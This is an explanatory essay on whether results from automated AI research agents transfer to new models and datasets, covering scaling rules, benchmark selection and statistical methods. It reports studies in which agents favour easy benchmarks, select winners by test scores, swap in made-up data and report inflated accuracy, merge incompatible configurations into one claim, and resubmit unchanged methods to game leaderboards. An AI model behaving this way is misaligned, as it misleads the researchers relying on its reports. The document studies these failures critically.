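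Settings also depend on one another. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025), the source of the batch size rule, also covers weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights slightly at each update. It reports that the best weight decay is proportional to the batch size when the model and amount of text are fixed. If an agent finds that a weight decay of 0.1 works best and someone then doubles the batch size, the best value becomes 0.2. A tester who keeps 0.1 may wrongly conclude that the agent's other changes don't transfer.

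nanochat handles much of this automatically. The user picks the number of layers, and the code calculates the width, learning rate adjustments, weight decay and length of training. The *nanochat* README requires any change to the code to work at every depth. The 24-layer test was therefore a test of the agent's changes combined with Karpathy's scaling rules. Someone who copies the same numbers into code without such rules might get a worse result.

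Scaling rules are a useful compromise between freezing every setting and retuning freely, as Wen and colleagues did in their tests on maths and coding. The settings can adapt to the new model, but the tester can't keep adjusting them until the method works. However, Lingle notes that a rule's fitted constants may depend on the training data and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), so a rule from one project may need refitting for another.

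### The time limit and the hardware

Training every candidate for five minutes makes the experiments comparable with one another. Karpathy points out that it also means the agent finds the best model for a particular machine within that time, and that results from different machines aren't comparable.

Suppose a shallow model takes 0.2 seconds per update and a deeper one takes 0.3. In five minutes, the shallow model makes 1,500 updates and the deeper one makes 1,000. The shallow model may reach a lower loss because loss falls quickly early in training, so the extra 500 updates can help more than the extra layers. Over two hours, when both have made tens of thousands of updates, the deeper model may well overtake it. A faster GPU has a similar effect to a longer run, because it fits more updates into the five minutes.

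The New Guard, a website that reran autoresearch on an RTX 5090, a GPU sold mainly for gaming, got results that fit this pattern. Models with five or six layers did worse because they received fewer updates in the time available, whereas in one of Karpathy's own sessions the agent kept an increase from eight layers to nine. The New Guard concludes that every structural change that added computation did worse because it reduced the number of updates. But it also reports that wider models did well, and width adds computation too, so the number of updates can't be the whole explanation.

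The agent in Karpathy's session also halved the batch size, though he had found the opposite to work for a 26-layer model. Both choices can be right, because a smaller batch gives a short run more updates, and extra updates matter more when a run has few. For people using computers much smaller than an H100, Karpathy recommends cutting the batch to as little as 16,000 tokens and the model to about four layers.

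The length of the 24-layer test depended on the number of parameters rather than on such a time limit, so a change that helped only in the first few minutes would have contributed little or nothing. The bundle's good result is evidence that at least some of the agent's changes also help in longer runs.

If research agents reported how many tokens each candidate processed as well as its final loss, an evaluator could tell whether a change makes the model learn more from each token or process tokens faster. Changes that improve learning per token are more likely to work on other hardware, since a change that speeds up processing on one GPU may slow it down on another.

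### Testing candidates in stages

Karpathy expects AI companies to have many agents tune small models and then, as Kahn quotes him, "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". In this kind of staged selection, researchers test many candidates using little compute, move the best ones to a larger model, and repeat until only a few are left. At each stage they can also adjust settings such as the learning rate, starting from scaling rules.

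Google researchers found the Lion optimizer, introduced in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), with a program that evolved thousands of candidate optimizers on tasks small enough to finish within about 20 minutes on one chip. The target tasks could be more than 10,000 times larger. If the search went on too long, scores on the small tasks kept rising while scores on larger ones fell. The researchers therefore tested promising candidates on progressively larger tasks and kept those that still did well.

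Lion moves every weight by the same amount at each update and uses the gradients only to decide the direction. Its updates are usually larger than those of AdamW, the standard optimizer, so it needs a learning rate roughly three to ten times smaller. Anyone who replaced AdamW with Lion and kept the same learning rate would probably have concluded that Lion didn't work. Even after staged selection and tuning, Lion was not significantly better than AdamW on some tasks with very large, high-quality datasets.

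Staged selection is attractive mainly because it costs less. At $24 an hour, training the 24-layer model once for each of Karpathy's 700 candidates would cost about $30,000. Testing them all on the 12-layer model costs about $1,400, at nanochat's estimated five minutes per run on the same machine. Testing the best twenty individually on 24 layers, with five runs each, adds about $4,300.

The savings come with a risk of discarding changes that help only larger models. For example, a search that began with 12 layers would have rejected doubling the batch size in the first round. Wen and colleagues also worried that ideas that failed on their small models might have helped larger ones. Researchers can reduce this risk by advancing a few low-scoring candidates to larger models when scaling rules or theory suggest they should improve with size.

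Each stage also leaves one fewer model size for testing transfer. Researchers who choose among candidates by their results on a 24-layer model need a model of another size to test how well the winner transfers. For a commercial model, the only unused size may be the full one, and the developer may be able to afford only one run at that size.

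## Research agents that choose their own benchmarks

Karpathy himself chose which larger model to test his agent's changes on. But many research agents choose the datasets and models, run the experiments and write the report without a human. If an agent picks four datasets because its method did well on them, its report makes the method seem more widely effective than it is.

Suppose an agent invents a method that has no effect and tries it on 20 datasets. By chance, the method will score slightly higher than the baseline on about ten of them. The agent can report four of those ten and truthfully write that accuracy rose on every dataset in the report. If someone had named four datasets beforehand, the method would have had about a 6% chance of beating the baseline on all four.

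### An invented task with twenty benchmarks

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tests how two open-source research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, choose benchmarks. Both agents can take a study from plan to finished paper without human help.

An agent might choose a real benchmark dataset because it is famous, or do well on it from memory. The researchers therefore invented a task called symbolic pattern reasoning. Each input is a sequence of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the answer is "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The agent has to develop an algorithm that predicts the answers.

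The researchers made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty. Each was harder than the one before in exactly one respect: the complexity of the rule, the number of different symbols or the length of the sequences. They gave the datasets random five-letter names and shuffled the list for every run. The agents had to pick four datasets and saw only each one's name and supposed best accuracy so far, which was higher for the easier datasets.

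Luo and colleagues generated 1,000 research ideas for The AI Scientist v2 with the accuracies in the prompt and 1,000 without. About a third of the ideas named specific benchmarks.

| Difficulty of chosen benchmarks | Accuracies shown | Accuracies hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 47.1% | 18.0% |
| Moderate | 16.4% | 17.9% |
| Standard | 11.5% | 22.6% |
| Hard | 9.0% | 18.2% |
| Extreme | 15.9% | 23.3% |

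An agent that ignored difficulty would choose about 20% of its benchmarks from each level. The AI Scientist v2 did roughly that until it could see which benchmarks had high accuracies, and then it strongly preferred the easy ones.

The prompt may have encouraged this, since it required the agents to justify their choice by how the benchmarks "align with your algorithm's strengths", which is close to asking for favourable ones. But it also set the goal of generalizing across rules of different complexity, and mostly easy benchmarks can't show that an algorithm does this. The preference isn't obviously strategic, because a benchmark with a previous best of 95% makes the agent's own accuracy look high but leaves only five percentage points for improvement.

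Agent Laboratory usually took the first four benchmarks on the list. It did so in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it selected benchmarks, although there are 4,845 ways to choose four from 20. Hiding the accuracies barely changed this. The list was in random order, so this amounted to a random draw and did no harm. Outside the experiment, lists of datasets often start with the most popular, so the same habit could lead many agents to test their methods on the same few datasets.

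Luo and colleagues also write that the agents avoided benchmarks on which their own methods did well. These experiments can't support that claim, because the researchers stopped both systems before either had run anything, so neither agent had results of its own to base its choice on.

### Choosing results after seeing the test scores

In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues examined whether test scores affect which study the agents select. Both systems generate several candidate studies, each with a plan, code and scores, and then select one to develop further or report. The researchers took sets of five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the best candidate on training and validation data had the worst test score. A system that selected on training and validation performance alone would make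 the same choice as before.

| Candidate selected | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Almost half the time, The AI Scientist v2 chose the candidate with the best test score and the worst scores on everything else. Each percentage comes from 20 projects with ten repeats each, so the 200 trials provide less evidence than 200 independent ones would, but a change from 0% to 49% is too large for this to matter much.

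As in the weak-to-strong study, a test score used to help select the winner is probably too high. This experiment can't show how large this inflation is in practice, because real candidates rarely combine the best test score with the worst validation score. Selecting among candidates with similar scores inflates the result less.

The agents' reports were also unreliable about which data they had used. In another experiment, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a legitimate method could reach at most about 80% or 70% accuracy. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of 20 runs and 97% in a fourth. It had made up its own dataset or used only part of the one it received, rather than looking at the test answers, and its papers sometimes didn't mention the change of data. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) describes similar behaviour in other systems, which generate placeholder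 data when an experiment fails and report results as if the analysis had worked. Before trying such a finding on new data, a tester may have to test it on the original dataset, because the agent never properly did so.

The agents' choice of measure was also arbitrary. Luo and colleagues gave them two equally valid versions of accuracy, one weighted towards sequences with many shapes and the other towards sequences with many colours. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape version in all 20 runs when the prompt listed it first, but reported both versions in 17 of 20 runs when the prompt listed the colour version first.

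### Inspecting the logs and code

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the full logs and code of AI-generated research, and they tested how much these help. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, look for four problems: inappropriate benchmarks, leaked test data, misused measures and selection after seeing test results. For each problem, half of 200 projects had it. The model was right 51.4% of the time when given only the paper, about the rate expected from guessing, and 74.0% of the time when also given the logs and code.

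The version of the audit with logs and code caught 87% of inappropriate benchmark choices but also flagged 42% of acceptable ones. If one in ten of 1,000 reports used an inappropriate benchmark, the audit would give 87 correct warnings and 378 false ones, so fewer than one in five warnings would be correct. The audit is therefore better for deciding which reports to read closely than for rejecting them.

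Later work supports giving reviewers more than the paper. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) had AI reviewers score 117 agent-written papers, and the scores fell sharply when the reviewers could also inspect the agents' files. The share of papers that didn't match the agent's files was 5% for Codex and 77% for Kimi Code.

Logs can show that an agent tried twelve datasets and reported four. If it ran only four, the logs contain no results for the other eight, and someone has to run those experiments to get them. An agent can also log every run accurately and still choose its datasets badly.

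### Questions from unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that poor choices by an apparently honest agent were a major problem. The team took the main research questions from two unpublished conference submissions and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of API credit. The researchers who wrote the submissions then reviewed the agents' papers. They had spent months on the same questions, so they could easily recognize a weak choice of data, but they also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach.

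Both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The reviewers objected to the writing and the lack of originality as well as the experiments, so the scores don't measure how well the findings generalize. The full reviews are more informative about that.

The paper that scored 2 asked whether changes to a language model's weights can control its personality traits. The reviewers had three complaints about its breadth:

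- **Traits:** the agent had used five (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) that seemed hand-picked, and its results didn't extend when it expanded the set to ten.
- **Data:** the training texts were few, and the agent had either written them itself or had a model generate them, with little justification.
- **Controls:** the agent compared its trait directions with random ones, but not with the effect of ordinary instruction training.

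The other paper was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm for when the model becomes less accurate on new data. It tried several signals from inside the model, found none that beat existing methods, and concluded that no internal signal would work. The reviewers called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

The agent proposed an alarm that uses only the model's outputs, but tested it mostly on synthetic data. The alarm's AUROC, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.76 on synthetic data and 0.60 on real data, so its advantage over chance fell by more than half. The review also notes that the agent didn't compare its alarm with the two leading methods on the real data, and that it wrote its own version of one of them although the original code was public. The review asks for more real datasets, but says they wouldn't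 change the review score.

Neither review criticizes the range of models. The personality study used Qwen models of several sizes and a Llama model, but this evidently didn't make up for the narrow choice of traits.

Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their results look better. Both agents had dropped ambitious positive claims and reported negative results. But small, artificial datasets make a negative result easier to get, because a real effect may not show up in them. An agent that chooses its own benchmark could therefore appear to show that nothing works by picking one on which no method could have succeeded. Audits that look for inflated scores would miss this problem.

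### One repetition with another model

Kirgis and colleagues originally ran the TabPFN experiment with Claude in OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents. To check whether the failures were specific to that setup, they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software.

| | Personality traits | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
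| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Not run | Similar failures, no score from the original authors |

The researchers say that the new run reproduced nearly all of the failures they had identified, which makes them more confident that a deficient setup wasn't the cause. This conclusion is reasonable for the TabPFN question. The new run changed both the model and the software, so if the new agent had succeeded, nobody could have said which change was responsible. Since it failed too, neither Claude nor OpenClaw is likely to be the whole explanation.

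The repetition didn't test any other research questions, however, so the broader claim that current agents can do the engineering in AI research but struggle with open-ended questions is still based on two questions. The TabPFN question may be unusually difficult for agents, and a second agent's failure on it can't rule that out. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and plan to test more papers and models.

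The findings also transferred more easily when they were described more vaguely, as happened when MechEvalAgent compared circuits in different models. Both Claude agents finished with more than half of their API budget unspent, while GPT-5.6 Sol used up its budget in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. All three runs support the claim that agents manage their resources badly, but only the Claude runs support the narrower claim that agents stop before they have spent their budget. Similarly, the Claude agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes to its data, while GPT-5.6 Sol found and used a dataset with a real change.

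### When a result doesn't survive a second run

A result is hard to reproduce on a new model or dataset if the same agent can't get it twice. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five conference papers from 2025, removed each paper's proposed method, and kept the data, evaluation code and older baselines. An agent running on GPT-5 then tried three times on each task to invent a better method.

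| Task and measure | Average of three runs | Best run | Baseline | Withheld human method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new categories without forgetting old ones (accuracy, %) | 30.75 | 80.42 | 86.75 | 88.01 |
| Processing materials science texts (micro-F1) | 14.08 | 42.25 | 83.50 | 84.90 |
| Finding the text that matches an image (recall, %) | 37.42 | 58.95 | 60.65 | 63.35 |
| Explaining predictions about time series (CPD-A) | 0.329 | 0.589 | 0.448 | 0.463 |
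| Reinforcement learning (average return) | 580 | 1,407 | 3,395 | 4,102 |

Only one of the 15 runs beat the baseline. The agent's best runs came fairly close to the human methods on several tasks, but its other runs on the first two tasks did much worse. On the first task, the best run scored 80.42% and the three runs averaged 30.75%, so the other two must have averaged about 6%. On the second, the average is exactly a third of the best score, so the other two runs, which produced no valid result, evidently counted as zero.

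Garikaparthi and colleagues call these runs "seeds", but the agent started afresh and developed its own method in each one, rather than rerunning one method with different random choices. The large differences between runs therefore show that the agent nearly matches the human method in some attempts but not others. This doesn't mean the method from the best attempt is unstable. The reported spread for the best run on the first task is only 0.07 points, which presumably comes from repeating the training with one method. To test a winning method, an evaluator should rerun its code with new random seeds instead of asking the agent to start again.

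The one success also depended on the measure. In the time series task, the agent's method beat the baseline by 31% on CPD-A but was 8% worse on CPD-Z, a second version of the same measure. Garikaparthi and colleagues report the average, an 11.5% improvement. An agent free to choose its measure could have reported only the 31% improvement.

In another run, Claude Code made a method look broader than it was by combining results from two configurations. One found the right text for an image 79.0% of the time but the right image for a text only 0.1% of the time. The other found the right image 79.26% of the time but the right text only 0.1% of the time. The agent reported 79.0% and 79.26% as the results of a single method, though no version of it could do both tasks. The researchers noticed this and invalidated the result.

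### Who should choose the new settings?

The main argument for letting a research agent choose its own benchmarks is that it knows its finding best. It has working code, and it may know what the method depends on. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong study, for example, an agent that understood how heavily its method relied on the student's own predictions could have named coding tasks as a likely weak point. Written rules can also improve an agent's choices. *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (2026) has agents look for datasets from different domains, consider excluding those on which baselines are already nearly perfect, and give a reason for each decision. Such rules might have reduced The AI Scientist v2's preference for easy benchmarks. But an agent that can see its results before it settles on the list can still find a good reason to exclude the benchmarks on which its method failed.

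A separate evaluator can read the claim first, then design a test to target the most plausible way it could be wrong. If the sarcasm heads might respond only to exclamation marks, the evaluator can test them on sarcastic sentences without any. Nobody could have planned that test before the agent had a finding. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, an AI reviewer with access only to the finished paper recognized that the agent had picked the "friendliest possible case" of personality traits.

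The agents in that study responded to such criticism mainly by adding caveats, so an evaluator should run the missing test itself. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of several AI reviewing tools, so the research agent shouldn't be able to choose its evaluator either. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) includes a useful safeguard for agents that build their own benchmarks, in which other AI systems attempt the benchmark and the agent never receives their results. However, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes the automated checkers that many systems rely on as biased and gameable. An evaluator with several attempts, such as MechEvalAgent with its three trials, may also be able to select a favourable setting.

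If a person fixes the settings before the run, the choice can't depend on the results. This is the idea behind preregistration, in which researchers commit to a plan before they see the data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends it for studies that use AI agents as participants, where researchers can otherwise switch outcomes or stop at a convenient moment. In *Aegix Pulse* (2026), which describes a system for generating personalized content, the dataset, evaluator, scoring rules and stopping criteria were fixed in advance, and failed attempts stayed in the record.

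Fixing everything in advance works best when the goal is known, as it was when Chen and colleagues hid a benchmark for each alignment failure. It works less well for open-ended research, because people can't tell which datasets will be relevant until they know what the agent has found.

For most findings, the person should still control the main test, but can fix a procedure instead of a particular dataset. In the sarcasm example, they could list twelve language models and ten sources of text before the run, then draw three of each at random once the agent has stated its claim. The evaluator would test the claim on all the models and sources drawn and report every result. It could then add tests aimed at particular weaknesses, labelled as additions. If a chosen model was too large for the hardware, the next one in the random order would replace it, so the evaluator would never have to choose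 a replacement.

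## How much evidence a few new models or datasets provide

Drawing three language models at random keeps a research agent from choosing favourable ones, but three is still a small sample. A finding that holds in only half of all language models would have a one-in-eight chance of holding in all three.

### What a run of successes shows

The transfer rate p is the share of models in a population for which a finding holds. If a tester draws k models independently and at random, the chance that the finding holds in all of them is p^k. When it does hold in all k, the one-sided 95% lower bound on p is 0.05^(1/k), the value at which this chance is 5%.

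| Models tested, with no failures | Lower bound on the transfer rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

The bound is the lowest transfer rate that fits the results reasonably well, not a best guess. A single failure among ten models lowers it from 74% to 61%. Failures are equally weak evidence about the rate. If the finding fails in the only new model tested, the transfer rate could still be as high as 95%, and three failures out of three only lower the upper bound to 63%.

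Each of the ten fixes for alignment failures was tested on one hidden benchmark, and all ten passed. This is weak evidence about any particular fix but much better evidence about the process that produced them.

### Related models count for less

Testers usually pick models that are free to download and fit on their hardware rather than drawing them at random, so the sample may contain no models like the ones they care about. If the question is about large models, adding more small ones doesn't help.

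Models from one family also tend to give the same result, because they share an architecture and much of their training data. Suppose a tester uses ten models from two families, and models in the same family always agree. The tester then has only two independent observations, so the lower bound is 22% instead of 74%.

Agreement is usually less than perfect. If ρ is the correlation between the results for any two of the k models, a common approximation for the number of independent models they are worth is

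effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

If the correlation between models' results is ρ = 0.5, ten models provide as much evidence as 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand provide slightly less than two would. A tester who can test only five models should therefore choose models from five developers rather than five sizes of one model. Those models may still not be independent, since developers often use similar web data and sometimes train on the outputs of each other's models.

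### Models and datasets as samples

Psychologists have a similar problem with their experimental materials. In *The generalizability crisis*, Tal Yarkoni argues that they treat participants as a sample from a population but rarely do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, although they want their conclusions to cover these too. This can produce many more false positives than the reported statistics suggest. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017) made the same criticism of brain imaging studies in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*. If an analysis ignores differences between stimuli, such as pictures of faces, its conclusions technically apply only to the stimuli used in the study.

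In experiments on AI models, researchers usually calculate error bars from the test questions alone. Models and datasets are in the same position as Yarkoni's stimuli. Suppose a research agent reports a training recipe that reduces deceptive answers. Its measured effect on model i and dataset j in training run k is

Y_ijk = μ + M_i + D_j + I_ij + S_ijk + Q_j.

Here μ is the average effect over all models and datasets. M_i is how far model i's effect departs from that average, D_j is the same for dataset j, and I_ij is a further departure specific to the combination of model i and dataset j. S_ijk comes from the random seed, and Q_j comes from using only n questions from the dataset, the same ones each time.

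Averaging m independent departures with variance σ_M² leaves a variance of σ_M²/m, and similarly for the other terms. If the departures are independent of one another, their variances add up. With m models, d datasets and s seeds for each combination, the variance of the average effect is

σ_M²/m + σ_D²/d + σ_I²/(md) + σ_S²/(mds) + σ_Q²/(dn).

The number of questions, n, appears only in the last term. With one model, the variance can't fall below σ_M² no matter how many questions, seeds or datasets the tester adds.

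The next table uses invented standard deviations of 8 percentage points between models, 5 between datasets, 4 for model-dataset combinations, 3 between seeds and 40 between individual questions.

| Models | Datasets | Seeds | Questions per dataset | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2,000 | 10.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 200,000 | 10.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 2,000 | 10.3 |
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 2,000 | 8.2 |
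| 5 | 4 | 1 | 2,000 | 4.5 |

The last three designs each need 20 training runs, but spreading them over models and datasets more than halves the standard error compared with repeating one experiment.

If the agent measured a 12-point reduction with the first design and accounted only for variation among questions, it would report 12 ± 1.8 points. For a claim about other models and datasets, the margin should be ± 21 points, so the agent couldn't be confident that the recipe helps on average.

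A tester with only one model can't estimate σ_M from the results and has to use a value from similar experiments. Two models give only a very rough estimate. If the effects on the tested models have a standard deviation of 8 points, the 95% margin for the average over models is ±72 points with two models, ±20 with three, ±10 with five and ±6 with ten, so going from two models to five is especially worthwhile.

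Even a precisely known average effect can mislead someone who plans to use the recipe on one particular model. If the recipe reduces deception by 12 points on average, and its effects across models are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8 points, it would increase deception in about 7% of models.

### Can a theory replace a larger sample?

Lakens, Tunç and Tunç (2022), in *There is no generalizability crisis*, object that researchers can't treat their experiments as a sample of all the possible ways to measure a psychological concept, because nobody can define that full set. The objection also applies to language models, since Trott found no clear principles for what would make a sample of them representative. Without a defined population, a lower bound of 37% doesn't apply to any particular population of models. Another reply, *Observing effects in various contexts won’t give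 us general psychological theories* (2021), argues that generalization comes from theories that explain what is general across different cases, not from repeating an observation in many settings.

In an earlier review of Yarkoni's paper, Lakens also argued that psychologists start with a hypothesis and test its predictions, so they aren't inferring general claims from their data. Yarkoni (2020), in *Induction is not optional (if you’re using inferential statistics)*, replies that a confirmed prediction supports a theory only if the result would have been unlikely had the theory been false. Most predictions in psychology don't meet this condition, because many other explanations also predict that one group will score higher than another. He contrasts these predictions with Einstein's 1907 prediction of gravitational redshift, which made sense at the time only in light of Einstein's own principle.

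How much a pass on one new model supports a finding depends on how likely a false finding would be to pass. Suppose a tester gives a circuit finding a 50% chance of being true, and a true finding would pass the test 90% of the time. If a false finding would pass half the time, as it might when the prediction specifies only "the middle layers", a pass raises the probability to 64%. If a false finding would pass just 5% of the time, a pass raises it to 95%, so one demanding test can provide more evidence than several easy ones.

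Testers can also use a theory to choose which cases to test. For example, a weak-to-strong method that relies on the student's own predictions should be tested in cases where those predictions are poor. But the theory itself needs testing, and the results still need error bars. Anyone who claims that a recipe reduces deception by 12 points on average has to specify the population that average describes.

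### Comparing methods over several datasets

When a tester compares a new method with a baseline on several datasets, one dataset with a huge difference can dominate the average score and make it misleading. Demšar's *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006) recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which treats each dataset as one observation. The tester ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, then adds up the ranks of the datasets on which the new method did worse.

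Suppose the differences on six datasets are +4.1, +3.0, +2.6, +1.8, −0.5 and +0.3 points. Rank them by size, ignoring sign, with the smallest ranked 1. The only negative difference has rank 2, so the negative ranks sum to 2. If the method made no difference, all 64 combinations of plus and minus signs would be equally likely, and only three of them give a sum of 2 or less. The one-sided p-value is therefore 3/64, or 4.7%.

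In a one-sided sign test on four datasets, even four wins give a p-value of 1/16, or 6.25%. So an agent that picks four benchmarks can't reach the usual 5% level with this test, and the agents in the study by Luo and colleagues had to pick four. Five wins on five datasets give 3.1%.

Dror, Baumer and colleagues, in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017), use partial conjunction tests, described earlier for several models, to estimate on how many of the tested datasets a method really helps. With enough questions per dataset, the tester can be almost certain that the method helps on all four, but this conclusion applies only to those four. The Wilcoxon test needs more datasets because it supports a conclusion about datasets beyond those tested, provided the tested ones are a fair sample.

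### Several chances to pass

Suppose a false finding has a 20% chance of passing a test on one new model, and a true finding has an 80% chance. If tests on several new models are independent, the amount of evidence they provide together depends heavily on the rule for combining their results.

| Rule | False finding passes | True finding passes |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 20% | 80% |
| At least one pass in three tests | 49% | 99% |
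| At least one pass in three tests, in each of three runs | 12% | 98% |
| At least two passes in three tests | 10% | 90% |

The 49% is 1 − 0.8³, and cubing it gives the 12%. The third rule matches MechEvalAgent's procedure if its evaluator can try another model after a failed prediction. Requiring a pass in all three runs then more than offsets the extra trials, if the runs are independent.

The evaluator's repeated runs probably aren't independent. If they were, a false finding would get the same verdict in all three runs only 25% of the time. Bai and colleagues got identical verdicts in more than 90% of cases for most checklist items. That figure includes good research, which should pass consistently, so it doesn't show how the evaluator treats false findings. But if false findings also got identical verdicts 90% of the time, 44% of them would pass all three runs instead of 12%, assuming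 a simple mixture of identical and independent runs.

Correlation between the three trials within a run has the opposite effect. If the evaluator tries three closely related models, a false finding that fails on one will probably fail on the others, so the extra trials give the finding less of an advantage.

Requiring two passes out of three tests works about as well as three independent runs with up to three trials each, and it needs only three tests. However, the evaluator must complete and report all three rather than stop at the first success.

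### The best of many attempts

How much an agent overestimates its best method depends on how many it has tried. If 150 methods are equally good and their measured scores are normally distributed, the best score will be about 2.6 standard errors too high on average. If each method's true accuracy is 60% and the test has 200 questions, the standard error is 3.5 points, so the best of the 150 will score about 69%. The bias grows slowly, from 1.5 standard errors for ten methods to about 3.1 for 700.

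Real methods differ in quality, which makes the bias smaller. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 6 points and the measurement error is still 3.5, the winner will score about 18 points above the average method. About 14 of those points will reflect real quality and about 5 will come from luck.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* compares agents with people on seven of its ten failures, using 30 ideas that Chen and colleagues collected from 28 experienced researchers. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But each of the agents' scores was the highest of about 150, whereas there were only about four human ideas per failure, each trained with three seeds. The highest score among four equally good methods is about one standard error too high, and the highest of 150 is inflated more, so selection alone gave the agents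 an advantage. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' figure is "biased upwards", and add that the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score.

An agent that keeps every change that beats the current record, as Karpathy's agent did, can keep useless changes by luck. Suppose 700 changes all have no effect and the loss varies randomly between runs. The first result has a one in two chance of beating the original loss, the second has a one in three chance of beating both earlier results, and so on. These chances add up to about six, so the agent would keep about six useless changes on average. Karpathy's agent kept 20, so luck is unlikely to explain all of them, though it could well explain several.

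Agents can also exploit the noise deliberately. Chen and colleagues found 39 confirmed cases of cheating, and in 26 of them the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Submitting the same method five times and keeping the best result raises the score by 1.2 standard errors on average. Only one of the 26 attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard, and its method already worked well.

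The simplest way to remove the bias from selecting a lucky score is to test the winner again on new questions, with new seeds, and report only the new score. The result still applies only to the models and datasets that the second test covers.

### Test sets that agents can reuse

New test data are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to reuse old data safely. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed one in *The reusable holdout* (2015). The agent has a visible dataset, and the evaluator keeps a hidden one from the same source. For each submission, the evaluator does the following:

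1. Calculate the method's score on both datasets.
2. If the scores differ by less than a threshold, which includes some random noise, return the visible score.
3. If they differ by more, return the hidden score with noise added, and deduct one unit from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

With a threshold of about 3 points, an agent whose method scores 74% on the visible data and 73% on the hidden data gets back 74%, so it learns only that it hasn't overfitted much. If another method scores 81% and 73%, the agent gets back roughly 73%. Dwork and colleagues simulated data with random labels, on which no classifier can really do better than 50%. After ordinary reuse of the hidden data, the accuracy measured on it was above 60%, whereas their procedure gave about 50%.

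The guarantee holds no matter how the analyst chooses each query, so it should apply to research agents too. But all agents that share results must share one budget, and they can't have any other access to the hidden data. The procedure also needs a large test set, because with only 200 questions, chance differences between the two scores would often exceed a 3-point threshold and use up the budget.

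Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015) describes a simpler approach, suited to leaderboards, that updates a participant's score only when a submission beats their previous best by a set margin. This makes resubmitting the same method much less rewarding.

Human researchers seem to have done surprisingly little damage by reusing public test sets. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues collected new test images for two popular benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points, but the best models on the old images were generally still the best on the new ones. This suggests that accuracy fell because the new images were harder, rather than because years of reuse had favoured the wrong models. Expecting the same from agents would be risky, because they can make hundreds of submissions in two days and sometimes resubmit a method to get a luckier score.

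Reusable test sets are also only a partial solution, because they protect against overfitting to a particular sample of questions, which affects only the last term of the variance formula. For example, a method that picks the most common answer to each maths problem will score equally well on the visible and hidden data, so the evaluator still needs other datasets and models to find out whether the method transfers.

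### What a failed transfer can mean

A finding may fail on a new model because it was never true, because it is true only of some models, because the tester implemented it badly, or because the test was too small to detect it. Some checks that take fairly little work would give different results depending on which explanation is right.

| Explanation | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
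| The finding was false | Repeat the original experiment with new data and seeds | The effect disappears there too |
| The implementation was poor | Run the tester's code on the original model, and look for a known effect in the new one | Either of these fails |
| The test had too little power | Calculate an interval for the effect on the new model | The interval includes both zero and an effect large enough to matter |
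| The finding has limited scope | Do all of the above | The original result holds, the code works and the interval excludes a useful effect |

A positive control is a test for an effect already known to exist. For a circuit, the tester could check that the code finds induction heads, which occur in models of many sizes. For a weak-to-strong method, the tester could train the student on correct labels. If that student doesn't outperform the teacher, the problem is in the student or the training code, and no method could have closed the gap.

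Suppose a tester is 70% confident that an effect exists in the new model. If the code would detect a real effect 90% of the time and report a false one 5% of the time, a negative result reduces the probability to 20%. If the tester has rewritten the code for a new architecture and it would detect a real effect only half the time, the probability falls only to 55%. A negative result is therefore much more informative after a successful positive control, which shows that the code can detect a known effect.

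Low statistical power is easiest to fix before the experiment. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the one-sided 5% level, the standard error must be at most the effect divided by 2.5. If the original effect was 12 points and an effect half that size would still be useful, the standard error should be at most 6 / 2.5 = 2.4 points. Planning to detect the full 12 points is risky because the original figure is probably too high, especially if an agent selected it from many attempts.

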